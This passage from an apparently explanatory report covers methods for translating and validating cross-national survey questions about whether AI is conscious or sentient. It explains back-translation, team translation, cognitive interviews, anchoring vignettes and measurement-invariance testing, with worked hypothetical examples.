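One way to avoid translation is to survey only people who know English, as Graziano and Christian did. Of their 202 participants, 94 were in the United States and 108 in other countries, including Mexico, Portugal, France, Poland and South Africa. All answered in English, and their answers were generally clear and articulate.

17 of the 108 people outside the United States connected consciousness with morality, and none of the Americans did. All but one of the 17 were aged 26 or under. Some may have confused "consciousness" with "conscience", but Graziano and Christian doubt that all of them did. Many combined morality with more usual ideas such as awareness, and one explained that conscience was part of consciousness.

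Participants' first languages may have led some of them to link consciousness with morality. French, Portuguese and Italian, like Spanish, use one noun for both consciousness and conscience, and their speakers may carry that connection into English even when fluent. However, only one of the 41 older participants outside the United States made the link. Language could explain this age difference if most of the older group were native English speakers, from Britain or Canada for instance. Otherwise, the link may be a newer idea among young people. The samples from individual countries were too small to compare.

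People fluent in English did not always associate the same things with the word "conscious". Asked in English whether ChatGPT is conscious, a student in Lisbon might say no because it has no sense of right and wrong, while a student in Chicago might say no because it feels nothing, and a pollster would count them as agreeing. Researchers who survey everyone in English could look for such differences by recording each respondent's first language and asking a few hundred respondents to define "conscious".

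## Translating a questionnaire and checking the result

Most people in the world could not answer a questionnaire in English, so anyone who wants their views on AI has to translate the questions. Survey researchers have two main procedures for this, back-translation and team translation. They can also check whether respondents in different countries understood the question and used the answer scale in the same way.

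### Back-translation

In back-translation, one translator translates the questionnaire into the new language and another translates it back. The survey team compares the two versions in the original language and corrects the translation where they differ. The method goes back to 1970, when Brislin, in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, studied the work of 94 bilinguals from the University of Guam in ten languages. Back-translation lets researchers check a translation into a language they can't read, but nobody assesses the wording respondents will see.

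Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give examples of back translation succeeding and failing. In one German translation, the "campaigning" that charities did came back as "election campaigning", which exposed a mistake. Back translation did not reveal a problem in a question about mood, where "downhearted and depressed" came back as "low and depressed". The German version used *depressiv*, which suggests an illness more than a temporary low mood. Another back translation raised a false alarm when "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation".

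Suppose a team wants to ask people in Japan whether any AI is conscious. The translator chooses *ishiki ga aru*, the usual equivalent, although it can also mean "awake". The back-translator sees that the question is about AI and writes "conscious". The two English versions match, so the team approves the item. But a respondent reads the phrase as "awake" and says yes because the chatbot on her phone replies at any hour.

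Back-translation can also make a better-worded item look like a mistranslation. If a translator replaced "sentient" with a Japanese phrase about feeling gladness or distress, the back-translation would not contain the word "sentient", and a strict checker would object.

In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr examined records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people compared the same back-translations with the original, they did not consistently flag the same problems. When native speakers checked the translations themselves, they found that back-translation had raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems.

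There is less evidence on whether other methods produce better questionnaires. In 2019, Behr and Hanke were still planning an experiment to compare back-translation with team translation. They cite an earlier experiment by Epstein and colleagues (2015), in which an expert committee added value to the translation of a health questionnaire and back-translation did not.

### Team translation

Many cross-national surveys now use TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Overview*, recommend it over back-translation and describe how it works. Two or more translators draft the questionnaire independently and note their doubts. They then go through the drafts question by question with a reviewer and survey specialists, usually changing a good deal. An adjudicator decides whether the translation is ready for a pretest, and the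 team may revise it again after the pretest. The team records its decisions throughout, so anyone who later finds an odd result can look up why the translators chose a word.

A second draft reveals choices that would go unnoticed with a single translator. If one Japanese draft has *ishiki ga aru* and the other has a phrase about having an inner life, the reviewers must ask what the English question meant. They may find that its meaning was never decided. Mohler and colleagues encourage translators to report such problems to the project's coordinators, since the English may need clarifying for every country.

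Some projects translate a rough draft of the questionnaire before they settle the English wording. Schoua-Glusberg and Villar (2014), in *Assessing Translated Questions via Cognitive Testing*, call this advance translation. It would suit surveys about AI sentience well, because a team that learned early that "sentient" translates badly could still rewrite the English question to ask about pleasure and suffering.

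Sometimes a language has no matching term. In the European Social Survey, which covers more than 30 countries, one team translated "employees" with two words because the nearest single word meant only people in administrative jobs. Mohler and colleagues advise translators to find the best approximation and record how it falls short. A note that the Japanese phrase *ishiki ga aru* can mean "awake" would warn researchers before they compared Japan with the United States, although it would not correct anyone's answer.

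Experts can still approve a word that respondents don't know. In one translation for the same survey, "herbal remedies" became *phytotherapie*, which an independent assessor judged correct, though most people probably didn't understand it. Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016), in *Assessment*, therefore distinguish the quality of a translation from how well the translated question works, which researchers can learn only by testing it on people.

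### Asking respondents what they understood

In a cognitive interview, a respondent answers a survey question and then explains how she understood it and why she gave that answer. Schoua-Glusberg and Villar recommend interviewing people who speak only the language of the translation. A bilingual respondent may use her knowledge of English to work out the intended meaning, or accept a phrase that sounds odd to people who speak only that language.

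Researchers tested a Spanish version of the statement "Smoking is physically addictive" on Latin American immigrants in the United States. Some respondents thought that *adicción física* meant an addiction to moving the arm back and forth to the mouth. Others gave answers that would have looked normal in the data, then revealed that they weren't sure what *adicción* meant.

*Design and Analysis of Cognitive Interviews for Comparative Multinational Testing* (Miller, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2011) describes 135 cognitive interviews held in seven countries. People elsewhere took "moral" to mean knowing right from wrong, but Germans did not understand the translated word that way, and the team decided to drop it. In Portugal, the team learned from the interviews that the translation of a question about the income tax authorities had left out income tax.

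People don't always answer consistently, even about their own pain. Of 68 people who rated their overall pain for the past week and then reported its frequency and severity separately, 19 gave inconsistent answers. Some had taken a painkiller and counted the pain in one answer but not the other. People may be at least as inconsistent about a machine's pain.

Cognitive interviews are slow, so most studies hold few of them. If one person in ten misreads a question, ten interviews have about a 35 percent chance of missing the problem (0.9^10). Behr, Braun and colleagues (2014), in *Item comparability in cross-national surveys*, instead put the follow-up questions into an online survey of 3,695 people in six countries. They wanted to explain why, in an earlier international survey, Americans, Canadians and Danes rated the importance of the right to civil disobedience at only about 4 out of 7,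 while Germans, Hungarians and Spaniards rated it 5 or more.

About half of the respondents said what ideas they associated with "civil disobedience". The table shows how many mentioned violence or destruction.

| Country | Mentioned violence or destruction |
|---|---|
| Canada | 24.9% |
| United States | 21.4% |
| Spain | 7.7% |
| Denmark | 7.0% |
| Eastern Germany | 5.4% |
| Western Germany | 2.5% |
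| Hungary | 2.5% |

Americans and Canadians were partly rating something different, although they had read the question in its original English. Behr and colleagues recommend specifying the kind of civil disobedience in future. But the misunderstanding explained only a little of the difference in ratings, and much of the gap was a real difference of opinion. Taking people's associations into account reduced the gap between Hungary and the United States from 1.32 points to 1.12. When the other half of the sample explained their ratings, many Germans, Hungarians and Spaniards complained that politicians ignored the public.

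An AI survey could use both follow-up questions. After asking whether any AI is conscious, researchers would ask half of the respondents what they associate with the word and the other half why they answered as they did. If 40 percent of Japanese respondents mentioned being awake or replying, and only 10 percent of American respondents did, the researchers would have good reason to suspect the translation. They would then need to check how far these associations accounted for the yes answers. People may also make up an explanation after answering, so their explanations may not fully match what they had in mind.

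### Giving bilinguals one language or the other

A survey that compares Mexico with the United States can't separate the effect of language from other differences between the countries. In a split-language experiment, researchers randomly assign bilingual people to answer in one language or the other. The two groups should hold the same views on average, so any difference beyond chance must come from the language of the questionnaire.

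Velez, Saavedra Cisneros and Gomez, in *Language Barriers*, compared English and Spanish survey responses from 3,026 bilingual Latinos across four studies. On questions about identity, attitudes and political knowledge, people with the same underlying view or knowledge tended to answer differently in the two languages. How good a translation seemed did not predict the size of this bias, so teams that rely on reading a translation carefully may miss it.

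Language can also change the opinion itself. Pérez and Tavits (2018), in *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions*, argue that speaking a minority language makes people think more about ethnic divisions when they judge politics. Rhee and Yang discussed a survey in Kenya that people were randomly assigned to take in English or Swahili. They proposed that language affects answers by bringing different political knowledge to mind and by changing which answers seem respectable.

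Such effects are hard to predict. In *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered*, Pérez and Lee expected bilingual Latinos to support COVID-19 protocols more strongly when interviewed in Spanish, a language associated with concern for others. In their experiment with 1,645 people, those interviewed in Spanish supported the protocols less.

An experiment on AI sentience should therefore vary the wording as well as the language. Suppose that researchers randomly divide 2,000 people who speak English and Spanish into four groups of 500 and get these results:

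| Question about current AI | Yes in English | Yes in Spanish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is any of it "conscious" / *consciente*? | 16% | 28% | 12 points |
| Can any of it feel good or bad, for example, be happy or suffer? | 11% | 13% | 2 points |

If speaking Spanish simply made people more willing to see minds in machines, both questions should show a similar difference. The extra 10 points for *consciente* probably come from the word itself. With groups of this size, the margin of error for those 10 points would be about 6.5 points, so a much smaller experiment would be of little use.

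The result might not apply to Mexicans who speak no English. A bilingual person who reads *consciente* may think of "conscious" and answer as if the question had used that word. If so, the experiment would understate the effect of the translation.

### Response styles

Even a perfect translation does not remove differences in response style. The two best-known styles are acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement, and extreme responding, a tendency to choose the ends of the scale.

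Response styles, such as a tendency to choose extreme or middling answers, vary between countries. In a comparison of 26 countries, *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research* (2006), Harzing found that people gave more extreme answers in their native language and more middling ones in English. Surveying everyone in English would therefore not avoid response styles, and could create a difference in answers between native English speakers and everyone else.

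Response styles may vary only modestly across cultures, however. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, studied several thousand students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The East Asian students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the Americans chose the extremes more often than the other three groups. But these differences were small and generally did not change how the groups compared on particular questions.

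In the ten-country chatbot experiment, one group of countries rated the chatbot 0.69 points more humanlike than the other on a five-point scale. Extreme responding could produce that gap by turning fours into fives only if about 69 percent of people in the first group marked 5 where people with the same view in the second group marked 4. Response style could explain some of the gap, but if it varies as little as Chen and colleagues found, it probably can't explain all of it.

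Researchers can look for a response style, such as a tendency to choose high numbers, by comparing answers to several questions on the same scale. In Behr and colleagues' online survey, Hungarians gave civil disobedience an average of 5.9 out of 7 and Americans gave it 4.5, but both groups gave five other democratic rights an average of 6.0. If Hungarians tended to choose high numbers, they would probably have rated the other rights higher than Americans did too, although averages this close to the top of the scale leave limited room for a difference.

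Acquiescence is easy to detect if a survey includes opposite statements. If 40 percent of respondents agree that some AI can suffer and 75 percent agree that no AI can, at least 15 percent must have agreed with both.

### Rating the same described cases

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary cases that every respondent rates on the same scale as the real question. Because everyone rates the same cases, differences in their ratings show differences in how they use the scale.

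King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Respondents also rated how much say five imaginary people without clean drinking water had. About 40 percent of the Chinese rated their own say below that of the least influential of the five, who could not vote and suffered in silence. After King's team adjusted for how respondents rated the imaginary people, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

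The same correction could work for ratings of a chatbot. Suppose that Ana in Mexico and Yuki in Japan both think that a chatbot feels something, and rate how much it feels from 1 (hardly anything) to 7 (a great deal). They also rate three imaginary beings:

| | Ana | Yuki |
|---|---|---|
| Being A feels faint discomfort in the heat and nothing else | 3 | 1 |
| Being B feels hunger and pain but has no emotions | 5 | 2 |
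| Being C feels pain, joy and grief as strongly as a person | 7 | 4 |
| The chatbot | 4 | 3 |

Ana gives the chatbot the higher number. But she puts it between A and B, while Yuki puts it between B and C, so Yuki thinks that it feels more. King and colleagues' simplest correction replaces each rating with its position among the vignettes:

- 1 if the chatbot is below A, and 2 if it is level with A
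- 3 if it is between A and B, and 4 if it is level with B
- 5 if it is between B and C, and 6 if it is level with C
- 7 if it is above C

Ana's corrected score is 3 and Yuki's is 5. If the numbers on the scale are evenly spaced for each person, a formula can also show how far the chatbot is along the distance from A to C:

corrected rating = (chatbot − A) / (C − A)

Ana: (4 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.25

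Yuki: (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67

The correction assumes that each respondent uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes and the real question. Ana would violate this assumption if her 4 for the chatbot meant "quite a lot, for a machine". The correction also assumes that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way, apart from random error. Vignettes about real animals would be risky, since people disagree about what a crab or a snail can feel. Describing the feelings directly is safer, but the translators must then translate "discomfort" accurately. In Miller and colleagues' interviews, some translations of that word suggested general unease instead of mild pain.

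Vignettes correct for differences in how people use the answer scale, but King and colleagues assume that everyone understands the question the same way, so the correction would not repair a bad translation of "conscious". Vignettes could still help to reveal one. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* uses them to find which of nine European countries use a scale differently from the rest. An AI survey could describe a machine that notices pedestrians and brakes for them but never feels pleasure or pain, and ask whether it is sentient. If 5 percent of Americans and 50 percent of Japanese said yes, the researchers would know not to compare the two countries' answers about real AI.

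### Definitions have to be translated too

A definition printed beside a question helps only if the definition translates well. The word "experiences" in the AIMS definition of sentience is hard to translate into Chinese as well as Spanish. A translator might use *jingyan*, but Chinese speakers commonly use "positive and negative *jingyan*" to mean the lessons of success and failure, which a model that learns from feedback plainly has. The definition would then lead careful readers to the wrong answer, and they might do worse than people who skipped it.

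The definition therefore needs the same tests as the question. In a cognitive interview, a respondent could put the definition into her own words and name one thing that fits it and one that doesn't. If she names a thermostat as something sentient, the translators should revise the translation.

### Language models as translators and respondents

Language models can already write fluent translations, so a team could use one to write an extra draft or to list the everyday meanings of *ishiki ga aru*. The team would still have to interview people, because respondents may misunderstand a question even when the translation is fluent.

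Using models in place of foreign respondents is much riskier. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT models of the time with those of people around the world. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70). Those models are long out of date, but later tests have not shown that the problem is solved. On *SimBench*, the best model tested in 2025 scored about 41, where 100 means predicting the distribution of people's answers perfectly and 0 means doing no better than assuming that every answer is equally common. Models did particularly badly at simulating specific demographic groups.

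The 2026 comparison of language models with the Moral Machine's visitors is less informative here because it used worldwide averages, which a model could match without matching most individual countries.

Questions about AI minds raise a further difficulty because developers train chatbots in how to talk about their own consciousness. Some of that training may affect the answers a chatbot gives when it answers as a farmer in Ethiopia. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to ask Ethiopian farmers the same questions.

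## How measurement invariance is tested

Interviews and experiments with bilinguals can reveal a bad translation, but many researchers have only the survey answers. They can look for signs of trouble in those answers with statistical tests of measurement invariance. A scale is invariant if answers relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that groups need not have equal scores on an invariant scale. For example, two countries can disagree completely about AI sentience on a scale that is invariant between them.

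### From an attitude to an answer

Nobody can observe directly how strongly a person believes that a chatbot has feelings. Researchers therefore ask several questions that should reflect this belief, and model the answer to each one as:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

In symbols, this is y = ν + λη + ε:

- The answer (y) is the number a respondent marks, for example from 1 to 5, when asked whether the chatbot can feel pain.
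- The attitude (η) is the strength of the underlying belief. It has no natural unit, so researchers fix its zero point and unit by convention.
- The loading (λ) is the number of points by which the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit.
- The intercept (ν) is the average answer of people whose attitude is zero.
- The error (ε) is everything else that affects this one answer, such as a misreading or a slip of the thumb.

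Errors average out over many people, so a country's average answer is its intercept plus the loading times its average attitude. Suppose that the average attitude is 1.0 in two countries and the loading is 0.8 in both, but the intercepts are 2.0 and 2.5:

Country A: 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2.8

Country B: 2.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 3.3

People in B score half a point higher although they believe the same thing. Their intercept could be higher because the translated verb also means "detect", or because people there tend to agree with any statement they read. A researcher who assumed that B's intercept was also 2.0 would calculate B's average attitude as (3.3 − 2.0) / 0.8 = 1.625, which is more than half a unit too high.

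### Configural, metric, scalar and strict invariance

Statisticians distinguish four levels of invariance. Each level keeps the requirements of the one before and adds another.

| Level | What must be equal in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which attitude | No numbers yet |
| Metric | The loadings | Relationships, such as how the attitude varies with age |
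| Scalar | The intercepts | Average attitudes |
| Strict | The variance of the errors | Nothing more about attitudes |

Configural invariance would fail if people in different countries grouped the questions differently. If adults in Vanuatu separated pride from happiness when judging chatbots, as they did in Weisman and colleagues' study, a combined score for the two would mean something different there than in the United States.

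Metric invariance, which means equal loadings across countries, matters when researchers compare how much more willing young people are than old people to see feelings in AI. Suppose the young are one unit higher on the attitude in two countries. If the loading is 0.8 in the first country and 0.4 in the second, the same gap will appear as 0.8 points in the first and 0.4 in the second, and researchers will wrongly report that age matters twice as much in the first, which can't happen if the loadings are equal.

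Unequal intercepts don't distort such a comparison, because a higher intercept raises the answers of young and old by the same amount. If the young have an attitude of 1.5 and the old 0.5, their average answers will be 3.2 and 2.4 in country A, and 3.7 and 2.9 in country B, a gap of 0.8 points in both countries.

If metric invariance holds, researchers can compare relationships measured in scale points, such as age gaps, across countries. They still can't compare correlations, which also depend on how much people's attitudes vary and how large the errors are. Comparing age gaps also requires that age affect the answers only through the attitude. If older Japanese respondents understood a verb differently from younger ones, the age gaps in Japan and the United States would not be comparable, even with equal loadings.

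With scalar invariance, people with the same attitude give the same answer on average in every country, so any difference between national averages must come from attitudes or sampling error. Countries A and B have metric but not scalar invariance, so researchers could compare their age gaps but not their averages. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, most applied studies don't test for strict invariance, because comparisons of averages and relationships don't depend on it.

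### Fitting the model in several countries

In confirmatory factor analysis, unlike the exploratory kind that Weisman and colleagues used, researchers specify beforehand a model of which questions reflect which attitude, then check how closely it can reproduce the data. In multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which Jöreskog proposed in 1971, they fit the model to the data from all the countries at once.

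Researchers first fit a model in which the loadings and intercepts can differ between countries. They then make the loadings equal, and then the intercepts too. Each restriction makes it harder for the model to reproduce the data. If the fit becomes much worse when the intercepts are made equal, the intercepts probably differ between countries.

The traditional measure of poor fit is the chi-square statistic, but with large samples its test flags even trivial differences as significant. Most researchers now rely on changes in two other indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the questions are unrelated, and a perfect score is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom (df), the number of pieces of information left over after the model has been estimated, and a perfect score is 0.

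CFI = 1 − (chi-square − df) / (chi-square of the unrelated model − its df)

RMSEA = √[countries × (chi-square − df) / (df × respondents)]

A scale fails at a given level if the added restriction lowers the CFI by more than 0.010 or raises the RMSEA by more than 0.015. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, attributes these limits to a 2007 article by F. F. Chen.

Suppose that 1,000 people in two countries answer four questions about a chatbot's feelings, and that the chi-square of the unrelated model exceeds its degrees of freedom by 2,000:

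| Model | Chi-square | df | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 8 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.045 |
| Metric (equal loadings) | 17 | 7 | 0.995 | 0.053 |
| Scalar (equal loadings and intercepts) | 80 | 10 | 0.965 | 0.118 |

Making the loadings equal lowers the CFI by only 0.003 and raises the RMSEA by about 0.009, so the scale passes at the metric level. A chi-square test would have rejected equal loadings, since a chi-square increase of 9 for three degrees of freedom is statistically significant. Making the intercepts equal lowers the CFI by 0.030 and raises the RMSEA by about 0.065, so the scale clearly fails at the scalar level. The researchers could compare how belief varies with age in the two countries, but could not say in which country belief is stronger.

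The limits are conventions. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire, uses the same two limits and adds others for a third index, but notes that there is no consensus on which indices or limits are best. A fall of 0.010 in the CFI also doesn't show by how many points a country's average is off. Researchers have begun to apply these limits to surveys about AI. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) used them in *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale* to test a four-question scale of general attitudes.

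In practice, scales often pass at the metric level but fail at the scalar level. Bratt tested six questions from the European Social Survey, three about trust in other people and three about trust in politicians, parliament and the legal system. The data covered nearly 547,000 respondents in 39 countries between 2002 and 2024. When he compared countries using Chen's limits, he found some support for equal loadings but none for equal intercepts. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) say that scalar invariance is particularly difficult to establish, and that without it researchers can't confidently rank countries by their averages.

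### One yes-or-no question is not enough

Many of the best-known figures on AI sentience come from a single question with a few fixed answers. Suppose that attitudes follow the same standard normal distribution in two countries, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In country A, people say "yes, sentient" if their attitude is above 1.0, and in country B they say it if their attitude is above 0.5:

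Country A: share of people above 1.0 = 16%

Country B: share of people above 0.5 = 31%

Twice as many people in B say yes, although belief is equally strong in both countries. The threshold corresponds to the intercept in the earlier model. It might be lower in B because the translated word is weaker than "sentient", or because people there are more willing to say yes to something they only half believe.

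But B would also reach 31 percent if its threshold were 1.0, as in A, and its average attitude were 0.5. The percentage depends only on the difference between the threshold and the average attitude:

share saying yes = share of a standard normal distribution above (threshold − average attitude)

The poll provides one number per country, but researchers would need two to separate the threshold from the attitude. Even with a million respondents, they could not choose between the two explanations.

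Small differences in the threshold can make countries' results differ by several percentage points even when their attitudes are the same. In the AIMS survey, 17 percent of Americans said that some existing AI is sentient, which corresponds to a threshold 0.95 standard deviations above the average attitude. In a country with the same attitudes, 11 percent would say so if the threshold were a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and 24 percent would if it were lower by the same amount.

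Anchoring vignettes could supply the missing information because respondents in both countries would judge the same imaginary beings. Researchers could also ask several questions about the same attitude. *Take-Home Message*, a chapter of an online course text, gives three questions per attitude as the minimum for multigroup confirmatory factor analysis.

This minimum exists because three rated questions have three variances and three covariances in each country, just enough to calculate three loadings and three error variances. With three questions, researchers can test whether the loadings are equal across countries, but not whether the questions reflect one attitude. Bratt avoided this problem by putting his three questions about trust in people and his three about political trust into one model.

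### Why a biased scale can pass

The test compares questions with one another, so it can miss a bias that affects all of them equally. Suppose people in countries A and B rate whether a chatbot can feel pleasure, pain and fear. The average attitude is 1.0 in both countries, all the loadings are 0.8, and all of A's intercepts are 2.0, so A's average answer to each question is 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2.8.

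| Intercepts in country B | Pleasure | Pain | Fear | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Passes, with no difference in attitude |
| 2.5 for pleasure, 2.0 for the others | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Fails |
| All 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Passes, with a false difference in attitude |

The test detects a half-point bias in the question about pleasure alone, because no difference in attitude could raise that question's average and leave the others unchanged. It misses the same bias in all three questions, because a stronger belief in B would produce exactly the same averages. The program then reports equal intercepts and an attitude 0.625 units higher in B, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

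Such a uniform shift could easily occur in a survey about AI. All three questions are likely to use the same verb for "feel", and if its translation also means "sense", respondents will find all three easier to agree with. A habit of agreeing among respondents would have the same effect.

Adding an opposite statement, such as "AI cannot feel pain", would help detect the habit of agreeing but would not expose the bad translation. A respondent who thinks robots can sense damage would agree with the original statement and disagree with its opposite, just like someone who believes robots feel pain.

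Bratt found what seems to be a real uniform shift. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round of the European Social Survey switched from interviews to questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust in those nine countries was much lower than in the rounds before and after, while the countries that kept interviewers had no such drop. People probably admit distrust more readily without an interviewer. Some of the drop may have been real if the pandemic damaged trust more in the countries that switched.

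A good test of comparability should have found more problems in that round. Bratt checked the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, using an approximate test that counts how many loadings and other item parameters differ between countries:

| | Round before | Round with mixed methods | Round after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in people | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Political trust | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

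The test found fewer problems in the round with mixed methods than in either of the others.

Invariance tests are better at detecting a bias when it affects some questions more than others. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) reports five experiments in which the researchers knew that something other than the trait being measured should affect the answers. In two of them, some participants watched a video explaining the rules behind a type of visual puzzle, then took intelligence tests that included such puzzles. Their puzzle scores were too high for their general ability, and the invariance tests detected this. The bias showed up in comparison with the other intelligence tests, just as a bias in only the question about pleasure shows up in comparison with the questions about pain and fear.

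In another of the experiments, everyone answered questions about free will, then questions about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. The researchers analysed the two sets of answers as if they came from the same questionnaire, and invariance failed badly. This suggests the test can detect when two groups are answering about different things. However, researchers had earlier analysed an experiment with the same design and concluded that invariance held, so the result may depend on how the test is carried out.

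### What researchers can do when invariance fails

Researchers who find unequal intercepts can still compare averages if they make assumptions about which questions are unbiased. The simplest approach is partial invariance. In the example where only the question about pleasure is biased, the researchers would let its intercept differ between the countries, base the comparison on the questions about pain and fear, and correctly find no difference in attitude.

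Two questions with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough, although Leitgöb and colleagues mention conflicting simulation studies. To find the faulty question, researchers usually look at how much the model's fit would improve if they let each intercept differ across groups.

This works only if the questions that agree are sound. Suppose the translator chose too weak a verb for both pleasure and pain, and only the question about fear is sound. The averages in B would be 3.3, 3.3 and 2.8. The program would identify fear as the exception, and the researchers would report a difference of 0.625 units that doesn't exist. They couldn't detect the mistake from the averages, though interviews with respondents could reveal it.

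When a survey covers many countries, partial invariance also makes it harder to know which beliefs are being compared. Kenya and Peru might be comparable on pain and fear, while Kenya and Vietnam might be comparable only on pleasure and pain. A ranking of all three would then combine comparisons of somewhat different beliefs.

The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, automates the choice. It begins with the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. It then searches for the average attitudes that leave as few loadings and intercepts as possible differing between countries, even if those few differ more.

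In the example with averages of 3.3, 2.8 and 2.8, treating the attitudes as equal leaves intercept gaps of 0.5, 0 and 0. Treating the attitude in B as about 0.21 units higher accounts for 0.17 points on each question and leaves gaps of 0.33, −0.17 and −0.17. Alignment produces the first solution because only one question differs.

As a rule of thumb, the method works if fewer than a fifth of the loadings and intercepts differ between countries, though it has also worked in some simulations where half of them did. Leitgöb and colleagues stress that it always produces the simplest account of the data. If the truth is more complicated because most of the questions are biased, the result will be wrong.

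Approximate Bayesian invariance assumes that many small differences exist between groups and roughly cancel out. Before the analysis, researchers specify that the differences should center on zero with a small variance, such as 0.01. That variance is a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95 percent of the differences should fall between −0.2 and 0.2. The program combines this expectation with the data to estimate the differences.

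The Bayesian approach suits surveys of many countries with slightly different translations. It works poorly with a single large bias, like the half-point one on pleasure, because it pulls the biased intercept towards the others and distorts the unbiased ones. The result also depends on the variance the researchers choose. They often try several and keep the smallest that still fits the data well.

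Other researchers test each question for differential item functioning, which means that people with the same attitude answer it differently depending on their group. One method adds a term to the model:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + shift × country + error

Here "country" is 0 for people in A and 1 for people in B. In the example, the shift for pleasure is 0.5 and the other two shifts are zero. This method needs fewer respondents than multigroup factor analysis. The basic version assumes equal loadings, so it can miss a bias that grows with the strength of the attitude. Researchers can add a term to detect this kind of bias.

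Researchers can't estimate a shift for every question at once. Three questions give three differences between the national averages, but the model would have four unknowns: the three shifts and the difference in attitude. They therefore have to assume that at least one question has no shift. In an AI survey, they could assume this for plainly worded questions about pain and happiness, once interviews had shown that people in both countries understood them the same way. They could then test whether the question with the word "conscious" has a shift.

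A failed test can also be informative. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a causal question as well as a statistical requirement. If Japanese respondents are more likely than Americans with the same attitude to call a chatbot conscious, something besides the attitude is affecting their answers. Identifying that cause might reveal more about the two countries than a corrected average would.

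### Whether comparisons require invariance

A scale can pass an invariance test and still give a wrong comparison if one group's answers to every item are shifted by the same amount. Leitgöb and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". Researchers have argued longer over whether failing the test makes a comparison worthless. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues take the strict view that comparing averages is meaningful only if the scale has been shown to be invariant.

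In *Non-Invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argued that scales often fail invariance tests for arithmetic reasons unrelated to culture. On a scale from 1 to 5, a country whose average answer is 3 can have a variance as high as 4. If the average is 1.2, most people must have chosen 1, and the variance can't exceed (1.2 − 1) × (5 − 1.2) = 0.76. Low variance limits how strongly answers to different questions can covary, so loadings tend to be smaller in that country even if people understand every question perfectly.

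In surveys about AI, loadings could well differ between countries just because of the limits of the scale, for example if almost everyone in one country denies that chatbots feel anything and opinion in another is divided. Models designed for ordered answers reduce the problem by estimating the thresholds between answers instead of treating the numbers as points on a continuous scale. But they still need enough people who say yes, and a sample of 500 with 2 percent believers has only ten.

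Welzel and colleagues also argued that the failures do little harm, because the scores still relate to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that several of Welzel and colleagues' key arguments were conceptually and statistically incorrect. According to Bratt, Meuleman and colleagues used real data to show that relying on these relationships with other variables can lead to biased measurements.

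Countries A and B show why. B's extra half point raises everyone's answer equally, so it doesn't change correlations within the country. Any correlation between seeing feelings in chatbots and supporting AI welfare laws, for example, would be the same with an intercept of 2.5 as with 2.0. Researchers could therefore find the expected correlation in both countries and still be wrong about which one believes more strongly in AI sentience.

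The dispute is also about what a score represents. In a reflective measure, an underlying attitude causes the answers, so a person who believes that a chatbot has feelings should tend to say yes when asked whether it can feel pain and whether it can feel joy. In a formative measure, the score is just a total. A count of how many AI services someone uses would be formative, because using a translation program need not make people more likely to use a chatbot. Welzel and colleagues regard measures of values as formative, which would make invariance tests much less relevant, but Meuleman and colleagues dispute this. Researchers could also treat a score for AI feelings as a total, but they could not then claim that it measures one belief.

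Welzel and colleagues' argument that most errors are random and cancel out in national averages over thousands of people is weaker. Averaging removes random errors but not differences in intercepts, so country B would average 3.3 with a hundred respondents or a million. *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023), their response to critics, maintains that failures of invariance result from differing averages on scales with fixed ends, and offers a mathematical proof. The proof supports that explanation but doesn't show that a particular translation is sound.

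Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), whose criticisms Bratt discusses, also deny that invariance is necessary. In their view, it can't replace "the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence". They still consider the tests useful for understanding data quality.

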